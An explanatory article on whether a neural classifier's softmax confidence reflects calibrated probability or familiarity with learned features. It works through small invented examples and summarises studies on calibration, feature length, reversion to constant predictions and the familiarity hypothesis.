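# Does a neural network's confidence measure familiarity or calibrated uncertainty?

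## What do confidence, familiarity and calibrated uncertainty mean for a neural network?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one category from a fixed list. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might output "7" with a confidence of 0.98. Other parts of a system often act on that number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic network should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor.

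Some people read a network's confidence as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, so that about 98 of every 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.98 should be right. Others read it as a measure of familiarity, meaning how strongly the input matches patterns that the network learned in training. The two readings often agree, since a network usually makes fewer mistakes on inputs that resemble its training data. They differ on some inputs, and a very small digit classifier is enough to show which ones.

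### From an image to a score

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The outputs of the last hidden layer are called features, written z. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes each feature as a pattern detector that, in the simplest case, is positive when its pattern is present in the image and zero otherwise.

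Our example is an invented network that distinguishes only the digits 7, 1 and 0, using three features: a horizontal bar at the top, a long downstroke and a closed curve. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few are so easy to name. A clear 7 has a bar and a downstroke but no closed curve, so we assign its features the values 3, 3 and 0.

The network then computes one raw score per class, the logit. It is a weighted sum of the features:

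sₖ = wₖ · z = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight of feature j in the logit for class k. Let the weights for "7" be 2, 1 and −1, those for "1" be −1, 2 and −1, and those for "0" be 0, −1 and 2. The logit for "7" is 2×3 + 1×3 − 1×0 = 9. The same calculation gives 3 for "1" and −3 for "0". Most networks also add a constant to each logit, which this example omits.

Logits can take any value, so the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

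pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For the clear 7, this gives about 0.998 for "7", 0.002 for "1" and almost nothing for "0". The largest number is the softmax confidence, maxₖ pₖ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a simple score for predicting both whether an answer is wrong and whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

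Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtract 9 from each logit of the clear 7, leaving 0, −6 and −12, and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. The overall level of the response has dropped out. Two other scores keep it. The max logit is simply the largest raw score:

max logit = maxₖ sₖ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends it for networks with many similar classes. Such a network may spread its probability over several of these classes, so an ordinary image gets a low softmax confidence because its exact class is hard to determine.

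The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took over from a family of models with roots in physics, pools the logits of all classes:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The minus sign makes a stronger overall response a lower energy. For the clear 7 the max logit is 9 and the energy is about −9.002. An exact identity links the three scores:

log(softmax confidence) = energy + max logit

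For the clear 7, the right-hand side is −9.002 + 9, or about −0.002, which is the logarithm of 0.998. A strong response raises the max logit and lowers the energy by nearly the same amount, so the two changes mostly cancel, and the sum reflects how far the top logit exceeds the others. Liu and colleagues see this cancellation as the reason to prefer energy for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibration

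The reading of confidence as a probability has a precise test. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, introduces it with a weather forecast: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. For a classifier the condition is

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share the same value. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into ranges of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller ranges:

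ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in range m and n is the total. Here are ten invented predictions, sorted into ranges of width 0.2. The two lowest ranges are empty and add nothing.

| Confidence range | Confidence of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 (wrong), 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
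| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70 (wrong), 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.92, 0.94 (wrong), 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.2×0 + 0.4×0.05 + 0.4×0.20 = 0.10. Most of it comes from the top range, where the average confidence is 95% but only 75% of the answers are right.

The ECE depends on how confidence is divided into ranges, or bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.06. Slight underconfidence in the middle range now offsets some of the overconfidence at the top. *V-ECE* (2026) lists the need to choose the number of bins as one of the estimator's faults, along with bias and a tendency to overestimate the error.

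A low ECE is also weak evidence of skill. Pavlovic describes a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. If seven pictures in ten are cats, its ECE is zero, even though it never distinguishes cats from dogs. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, and it depends on the mix of inputs in that collection.

When a network is badly calibrated, a common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

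adjusted confidence = maxₖ [exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)]

Engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers confidence, which is usually what is needed because modern networks are often overconfident. With T = 2, the logits of the clear 7 become 4.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and its confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.95. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and later inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the fitted T is not guaranteed to work when that assumption fails.

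### Kinds of uncertainty, and kinds of unfamiliar input

A prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. The first kind is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. More training images will not settle which digit the writer meant, but more information about this particular digit, such as a recording of the pen's movement, might. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that more information about an input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

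Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on digits that is shown a picture of clothing.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. Some measure epistemic uncertainty by how much a model's predictions vary, others by how much information new data would bring, and others by how thinly the training data cover the region around an input. The last definition makes epistemic uncertainty the same thing as unfamiliarity, so nobody using it can ask whether the two differ. The question stays open only if epistemic uncertainty means lack of knowledge about the answer and familiarity means a match with learned features.

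An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, like the picture of clothing. A 7 photographed through a dirty lens may also be out-of-distribution, even though "7" is still the correct label. A novel class is a narrower concept. It is a category absent from training, so no label on the network's list is correct for it. Dietterich and Guyer mention newly discovered species and, for a network that recognises road vehicles, electric unicycles. Researchers call detecting inputs from novel classes open-set recognition.

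Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open-Set Recognition* that softmax probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to one of the known classes, so open-set recognition requires a separate score for whether it does.

### Four inputs to a digit classifier

Guo and colleagues define confidence as the probability of correctness. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the max logit works as a detector of novel classes mainly because novel objects lack familiar features, rather than because the network detects anything new in them. Applying this to softmax confidence takes a further step, since softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

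The invented network receives four images: a clear 7, a digit with a short bar that could be a 1 or a 7, a photograph of a shoe, and another shoe photograph in which the edge and laces happen to form a bar and a downstroke. The feature values below are assumptions chosen to make the cases clear. The scores are calculated from them using the formulas above.

| Input | Features (bar, downstroke, curve) | Logits (7, 1, 0) | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy |
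|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 3, 3, 0 | 9, 3, −3 | 0.998 | 9 | −9.00 |
| Between 1 and 7 | 1, 3, 0 | 5, 5, −3 | 0.50 | 5 | −5.69 |
| Shoe | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | −1.32 |
| Shoe with strokes like a 7 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 7, 2, −1.5 | 0.993 | 7 | −7.01 |

The clear 7 should get a high score whether confidence measures familiarity or calibrated uncertainty. Its features are strong and appear in their usual combination, and the answer is very probably right.

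The two meanings of confidence imply different values for the ambiguous digit. The probability of being right should be about 0.5, because half of all such images are 7s and half are 1s. If confidence is feature match, it should stay fairly high, because the network has learned these ordinary pen strokes well. In the table, the softmax confidence behaves like a probability and falls to 0.50. The max logit behaves like a measure of familiarity, since its value of 5 is only a little below the 6 that a clean 1 with the same downstroke would get.

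Both readings predict a low score for the plain shoe. No digit is the right label, so the probability of being right is zero. The shoe also activates few learned features, so the match is weak. But softmax cannot give a top score of zero, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes. The largest is always at least 1/K for K classes, which is a third for this network and a tenth for one that covers all ten digits.

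The two readings give opposite results for the shoe with strokes. The probability that "7" is the right label is still zero, but the feature match is nearly as strong as for a real 7. All three scores in the table are consistent with the feature match. Softmax confidence is 0.993, and temperature scaling with T = 2 only lowers it to 0.91.

Someone who reads confidence as a probability has two replies to this case. The first is that the softmax output only gives probabilities among digits. If the image must be a 7, a 1 or a 0, then "7" is a sensible choice, and a different score is needed to judge whether the image is a digit at all. This reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that confidence tells a user how far to trust an answer when the input could be anything.

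The other reply is that one bad case does not refute calibration. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.99, and 10 of them are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that level even if all 10 errors are shoes with strokes like a 7. The score can therefore measure how well each image's features match and still equal the fraction of answers that are right over the whole collection. If such shoes later make up half of the inputs at that level, about half of the answers will be wrong, even though each image still gets the same score.

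Researchers often compare scores by how well they separate two groups, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The two digits and two shoes in the four images form four digit-shoe pairs. The clear 7 has higher softmax confidence than both shoes, while the ambiguous digit scores above the plain shoe but below the shoe with strokes. The digit therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it at 0.75, but a network that had been well calibrated would then be right twice as often as its confidence implies.

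## How does a match between input and learned features become a confident output?

The logits of the invented digit classifier were weighted sums of its features. Pearce and colleagues rewrite that sum in geometric terms, which separates the strength of the features from how they are combined. They wanted to explain why softmax confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than chance. In published comparisons its AUROC was mostly between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods built to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Yet many researchers held that softmax confidence cannot reflect a lack of knowledge, because no part of an ordinary network is designed to lower it on unfamiliar inputs. If they were right, its AUROC should be no better than 0.5, the level of chance.

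### Length and angle

The features z and the weights wₖ of a class can be drawn as two arrows from the same starting point. The logit is then

sₖ = wₖ · z = |wₖ| × |z| × cos θₖ

where |wₖ| and |z| are the lengths of the arrows and θₖ is the angle between them. The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The clear 7 has features 3, 3 and 0, so its feature length is about 4.24. The weights for "7" have length 2.45 and the cosine is 0.87, and the three numbers multiply to the logit of 9. The plain shoe has a feature length of only 0.41.

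Feature length measures how strongly the input activates the learned patterns. The cosine measures how closely the mixture of activated patterns matches the mixture that a class's weights favour. Pearce and colleagues use "familiarity" only for the largest cosine over all classes. In the broader sense, an input is familiar if it activates the learned patterns strongly and in a usual combination, which involves both feature length and cosine.

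Feature length acts as an inverse temperature. Doubling every feature doubles every logit, which has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5. If k is the top class and the logits have no added constants,

softmax confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(|z| × (|wⱼ| cos θⱼ − |wₖ| cos θₖ)))

with the sum running over all classes other than k. The inner bracket is negative for each of them, because k has the largest logit. A longer z therefore pushes the exponentials towards 0 and confidence towards 1. A shorter z pushes them towards 1, and confidence falls towards 1/K. Temperature scaling applies one constant to all inputs, whereas feature length gives each input a temperature of its own.

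### Three classes, 120 degrees apart

In a simple example, three classes have weight vectors of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with no constants added to the class scores. "Aligned" features point in the same direction as one class's weights. "Midway" features point halfway between the weights of two classes, 60 degrees from each.

| Input | Feature length | Largest cosine | Logits | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy |
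|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, aligned | 6 | 1 | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 | 6 | −6.00 |
| Weak, aligned | 2 | 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 | 2 | −2.09 |
| Strong, midway | 6 | 0.5 | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 | 3 | −3.69 |

The midway input has the lowest softmax confidence, but the weak input has the lowest max logit. Energy gives the same result as the max logit. Softmax confidence is thus most sensitive to competition between classes, while the other two scores respond more to a weak match with every class. An engineer who rejects the input with the lowest score would discard a different image depending on whether the score is softmax confidence or max logit.

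Softmax confidence also changes very little with input length once the features are strong. Halving the length of the strong aligned input, from 6 to 3, halves its max logit but lowers its confidence only from 0.9998 to 0.978. Its confidence would drop below 0.5 only if the length fell below 0.46.

Midway features can produce a low score because the input is ambiguous, like the digit between a 1 and a 7, or because it contains two objects. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, imagine a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a photograph of both animals. The features of both are clearly present, yet softmax can give each class only 0.5. The score is then a poor guide to how well the network recognised what was in the picture.

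Real blends tend to change length and angle together. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that mixup, a technique that blends training examples, produces features that point between the classes and are shorter than ordinary ones. The midway input in the table keeps its full length only to isolate the effect of the angle.

Most networks have more features than classes, so part of z can lie outside the space spanned by the class weights. Suppose a fourth input has a feature vector of length 6, with a component of length 2 along one class's weight vector and the rest at right angles to all three weight vectors. Its largest cosine is 0.33, and its logits are 2, −1 and −1, the same as those of the weak aligned input. An image that activates the usual patterns faintly and one that activates many patterns in an odd combination can therefore produce identical logits, and no score based only on the logits can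 distinguish them.

Pearce and colleagues explain how softmax ranks familiar inputs relative to unfamiliar ones. They draw no conclusions about calibration, and nothing in this geometry makes a confidence of 0.91 correspond to an accuracy of 91%.

### Evenly spaced classes

Their first explanation for that order is how trained networks arrange their class weights. The arrangement matters because turning features away from a class does not always lower confidence. Pearce and colleagues give a counterexample with class weights that point left, right and up. Features of length 1 that point right have a confidence of 0.665. If they turn slightly downwards, to (0.9, −0.44), the largest cosine falls to about 0.9, but confidence rises to 0.70 because the logit for "right" falls by only 0.1 while the logit for "up" falls by 0.44.

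Even spacing largely prevents this. It means that all weights have the same length, every pair is separated by the same angle and the arrows add up to zero. For K weights of length 1, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1) cos θ. Setting this to zero gives

cos θ = −1 / (K−1)

which is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten and just over 90 degrees for a hundred. With two classes, a smaller largest cosine then always means lower confidence at a given feature length. With three, confidence falls when aligned features turn towards another class or tilt straight out of the plane of the weights. Some combinations of the two movements still break the rule. The fourth input above has a smaller largest cosine than the midway input, 0.33 against 0.5, but a higher confidence, 0.91 against 0.50.

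Training favours even spacing because the usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct label. The loss is lowest when the features of each class form a tight cluster, as far as possible from the other clusters. Pearce and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which the clusters are equally large, have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and lie at the same distance from the origin. They also measured the last layers of several trained networks and found small added constants, weights of similar length and angles close to those predicted. Networks with many classes deviated somewhat because the weights of related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in slightly similar directions.

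One experiment tested whether the layout of the class weights affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It froze the class weights of a small convolutional network in various layouts and trained the remaining layers. The training images were three classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Every layout reached a test accuracy of around 99.5%, but the AUROCs for detecting the clothing images differed greatly, and only the evenly spaced layout and ordinary trainable weights scored high. Accuracy on digits therefore did not show which layouts would fail to detect clothing. The experiment covers one small network and one pair of datasets, with three runs per layout, but because it changes the layout deliberately, it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across finished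 networks would be.

### Layers as filters

Good spacing only helps if unfamiliar inputs land in the gaps between classes or near the origin. Pearce and colleagues attribute this tendency to filtering. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over the image, and each grid responds most strongly where the local pattern matches it. Training shapes the grids to pick out patterns that distinguish the classes and discard everything else. An unfamiliar image seldom contains these patterns, so its feature vector tends to be short. Any it does contain rarely occur in the usual combination, so the largest cosine tends to fall too. Both effects appeared in ResNet18, a standard image network, after training on several datasets.

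Their most literal test of the filter used digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels. There are 2⁸¹ possible images of this size, about 2.4 million billion billion. They drew 2²⁷ of them at random, roughly 130 million, and looked at the five with the highest confidence for each digit. These images were noisy but contained strokes like those of the digit. This fits the filtering account, but they judged the likeness by eye, and the few most confident images are little help in estimating how often random noise gets a high score.

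Depth appears to strengthen the filter. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of convolutional blocks on either digits or clothing, and used the other dataset as unfamiliar input. As they added blocks, accuracy soon levelled off but AUROC kept improving. They suggest that deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, and that an unfamiliar input is less likely to contain a whole familiar part than a familiar edge. Blurring the familiar parts of an image would test the link between missing features and low confidence more directly.

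They condense the whole account into one formula, for weights of length 1:

softmax confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K−1) × exp(−|z| × (1/(K−1) + largest cosine)))

The formula is exact for the two aligned inputs in the table, but for the midway one it gives 0.995 instead of 0.50. It assumes that the features point equally far away from every class except the top one, which rules out a second class that fits about as well. Pearce and colleagues present it as a simplification that gives up accuracy for readability. It shows how weak features lower confidence, but not how ambiguity does.

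### Reversion to a constant prediction

If feature length shrinks to zero, the input no longer affects the output, which then depends only on the network's biases, the constants it adds at each layer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks often approach this state on unfamiliar inputs, and that the remaining output is usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

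Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text. For each collection of test inputs, they trained a simple model to distinguish those inputs from the training data and used that model's success as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant guess. The more unfamiliar the collection, the closer the predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three training losses.

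One of these losses helps rule out the simpler explanation that classifier outputs could approach an even split merely because all the output numbers get smaller. Kang and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict a quantity together with its variance. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, which a return to the cautious constant would explain but shrinking outputs would not.

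They traced the mechanism layer by layer in networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, a smaller share of each layer's activity lay in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to. The signal weakened from layer to layer, especially in the later ones. When they replaced it with zero near the end of the network, the biases alone produced almost exactly the constant guess. A proof for simplified networks similarly shows that training leaves each layer sensitive to a narrow set of directions, and that inputs outside them lose most of their strength.

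The constant guess has low confidence only if no class dominates the training data. If 80% of the training images showed healthy tissue, a network that reverted fully to this guess would label a meaningless image "healthy" with a confidence of about 0.8.

The choice of loss can make reversion useful. Kang and colleagues considered a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives an average reward of −3.5, so a network that predicts rewards should decline when it reverts. Their network declined more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier used on the same task almost never declined, and its reward on the unfamiliar images was far lower.

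Reversion is only a tendency, however, and Kang and colleagues do not fully explain when it occurs. They report that it does not occur for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

### Scaling up an input

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's softmax confidence toward 1, which seems to contradict reversion. A ReLU network's layers replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the logits grow linearly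 with α, so confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear function in the final region.

As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, its features grow longer and their direction approaches a fixed one. Suppose that a meaningless input to the three-class network has aligned features of length 0.2, which give a confidence of 0.40. If the earlier layers also add no constants, multiplying the input by 30 multiplies its features by 30. Their length becomes 6 and confidence rises to 0.9998, although the input is no more like a member of the class than before. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because for any fixed temperature T, a large enough α still produces high confidence.

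The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness. Pearce and colleagues therefore regard magnification as a poor model of unfamiliar images. They argue that a photograph of an unknown object is not a brighter version of a known one, even though magnification is the most obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram.

An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that limiting pixel values does not by itself prevent high confidence on noise. They searched for the smallest factor α by which they had to multiply a random noise image to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). When they clipped the magnified images back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9%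 of them still had a confidence above 95%. These images are unusual, though, since a factor of 28 leaves about 96% of the clipped values at full brightness, and the researchers had chosen the factor for its effect on confidence.

On unfamiliar images that nobody had tuned, the same networks behaved more as Pearce and Kang would expect.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
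| MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 |

Confidence fell in every case, and for the digit network it fell least on letters, which share strokes with digits. But reversion was far from complete, since confidence was still very high, at 0.764, on photographs that mostly have no correct label on the list.

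Hein and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value. The improvement did not carry over to CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images. The network's average confidence on those stayed at 0.764.

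The proof applies to data whose values have no natural limit, such as some sensor readings, and its method also works when someone can search for images that raise confidence. Kang and colleagues describe what usually happens when ordinary images or texts come from an unfamiliar source. The two findings are compatible because they cover different settings, with feature length growing in the first and shrinking in the second.

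### Extrapolation and feature overlap

Magnified inputs are an extreme form of extrapolation, in which an unfamiliar input gets confidence at least as high as the training data. Pearce and colleagues asked how much such extrapolation contributes to errors on standard benchmarks. They compared softmax confidence with a density score, which measures how common a set of features is in the training data. Suppose the training features in the three-class example all have lengths near 6. An aligned input with features of length 12 would have an even higher softmax confidence and max logit than the training inputs, but its density score would be low because no training input had features that long.

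The density score cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one when both produce the same features, which Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap. The shoe whose edge and laces resemble a 7 is nearly an example. They found a real case in which a network trained on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, labelled handwritten digits as boots with high confidence.

They trained ResNet18 on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. From the density score's improvement over softmax, they estimated the combined harm from extrapolation and from ambiguous training images, which are hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones because they legitimately have low confidence. They attributed the density score's remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to feature overlap.

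| Trained on | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

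The softmax column uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and did slightly better than the largest probability. The overlap figure for CIFAR-10 corrects a misprint in the paper, which gives 0.7% where its AUROC implies 10.7%.

On average, overlap reduced performance more than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against common intuition in the field. Overlap had the larger effect for the three colour datasets, but the order was reversed for digits and clothing. The method also counts any weakness in the density model as overlap. Although Pearce and colleagues tuned that model extensively, part of the 0.175 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating density for a hundred classes.

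Overlap almost disappeared in a second set of tests, which used networks first trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. The average AUROC was 0.995 for entropy and rounded to 1 for density. Broader training may well produce features that separate more kinds of images. But these tests also used different datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the earlier training.

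### Feature length in newer work

Recent studies support the link between unfamiliarity and short features. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) examines networks trained on images without labels. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, features were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. Swapping the datasets gave the same pattern, so the effect does not require labels or softmax. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that, in ordinary classifiers, the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near the origin rather than along the boundaries between classes. In the three-class example, unfamiliar inputs would therefore resemble the weak input more than the midway one, which is a reason to prefer scores that keep the overall level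 of the response.

According to Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the claim that short features indicate unfamiliarity "does not hold generally", and earlier support for it came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In many of the 44 networks they studied, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs, feature length varied strongly both between and within classes, so a length that is unusually short for one class may be normal for another. Pearce and colleagues had seen little variation in feature length within the training data of their smaller networks, and their proof assumes equal average lengths.

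Short feature vectors can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Müller and Hein studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training features spread in each direction. In several networks, inputs with short feature vectors were close to a class average whether or not they were familiar, so plain black or single-colour images often passed as familiar. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across the 44 networks, which suggests that much of the useful information was in their direction. This result applies to a distance score and leaves open how well length would work within softmax confidence or the max logit.

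Feature length may also help with calibration. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, observed that softmax confidence bunches near its maximum while feature length, measured as the sum of the absolute feature values, still varies from image to image. Blurry or otherwise difficult images had shorter features even when their softmax confidence was high. Their method used feature length during training to set the amount of label smoothing for each image. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. The method lowered the expected calibration error on several image benchmarks without reducing accuracy. It used feature length to help the network learn better probabilities, not as a probability itself.

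## What shows that confidence falls because familiar features are missing?

Short feature vectors are expected if unfamiliar images lack the patterns a network has learned. But we can't tell from length alone which patterns are missing, or whether they belong to the object or its background. New patterns could also lower a logit by activating features with negative weights for the leading class. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that confidence falls because of missing patterns rather than new ones, and they tested it by examining individual features.

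### Fewer active features

They trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then ran it on images from all ten. For each image, they counted the active features, meaning those whose value exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, images from the known classes had about 10 active features on average, and images from the four novel classes had about 6. Images from the known classes had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

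This count cannot distinguish missing patterns from a general weakening of the features. If a novel image reduced every feature's activation by 40%, fewer features would pass the threshold even though none had disappeared. The count also weights all features equally, including any that respond to grass or sky.

### Blurring the object

Dietterich and Guyer looked for features that depend on the object itself, using PASCAL VOC, a photo collection in which people have outlined the objects. They kept photographs of single objects, added related ImageNet images for training, and randomly split 15 classes into eight known ones, such as bird, dog and train, and seven novel ones, such as cat, bus and sofa. They then copied each image of a known class and heavily blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background sharp. A feature that changes between the two versions must depend at least partly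 on the object. The test can miss features that respond only to an object's outline, which stays visible after blurring.

For each class, they averaged the change in each feature:

change in feature j = average of (zⱼ in the original − zⱼ in the blurred copy)

A change above 0.02 marks a presence feature, which is more active when the object is visible. A change below −0.02 marks an absence feature, which is more active when the object is gone. In the invented digit classifier, the bar would be a presence feature for "7", because erasing the digit weakens it. A feature that responds to blank paper would be an absence feature.

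The effect of these changes on the logit depends on the sign of the weight. Erasing a 7 weakens the bar, which has a positive weight for "7", so the logit falls. Erasing the digit also leaves more blank paper, which lowers the logit further if blank paper has a negative weight for "7". Dietterich and Guyer reasoned that a novel object should act much like blurring. Its logit should be low mainly because presence features with positive weights are weak and absence features with negative weights are strong.

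To check this, they compared what each feature contributed to the logit of a novel image with what it usually contributed in known images of class k:

drop due to feature j = average of wₖⱼzⱼ over class k − wₖⱼzⱼ in the novel image

Adding up the drops within each type gives four numbers per image. Here they are for image 838, which had the lowest max logit of all 857 novel images.

| Feature type | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the feature | Effect of blurring on the logit | Drop in image 838 |
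|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Positive | Weaker | Falls | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Negative | Stronger | Falls | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Positive | Stronger | Rises | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Negative | Weaker | Rises | 0.130 |

For image 838, positive presence features account for 83% of the total drop of 7.526, and negative absence features account for another 15%. This image is the most extreme case, so the results for all 857 images are stronger evidence. Across those images, positive presence features also produced nearly all of the variation in the max logit, and negative presence features contributed almost nothing.

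The drop reversed for the novel images with the highest max logits, which activated the positive presence features more strongly than an average member of the known class. The max logit therefore could not identify these images as novel. An attacker could try to produce the same effect by strengthening familiar features, a risk that *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines.

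### What the breakdown proves

A logit is a sum, so one can always divide a fall in it among the features, whatever its cause. The division still provides evidence against the rival explanation, that novel objects lower the logit by activating features that count against the class. If that were true, large drops should appear among features with negative weights that the known object does not strengthen. Some of those features could be missing from the table, because blurring a 7 hardly changes a feature for closed curves. But Dietterich and Guyer report that their conclusions stayed the same with a cutoff of zero, which assigns practically every feature to one of the four types.

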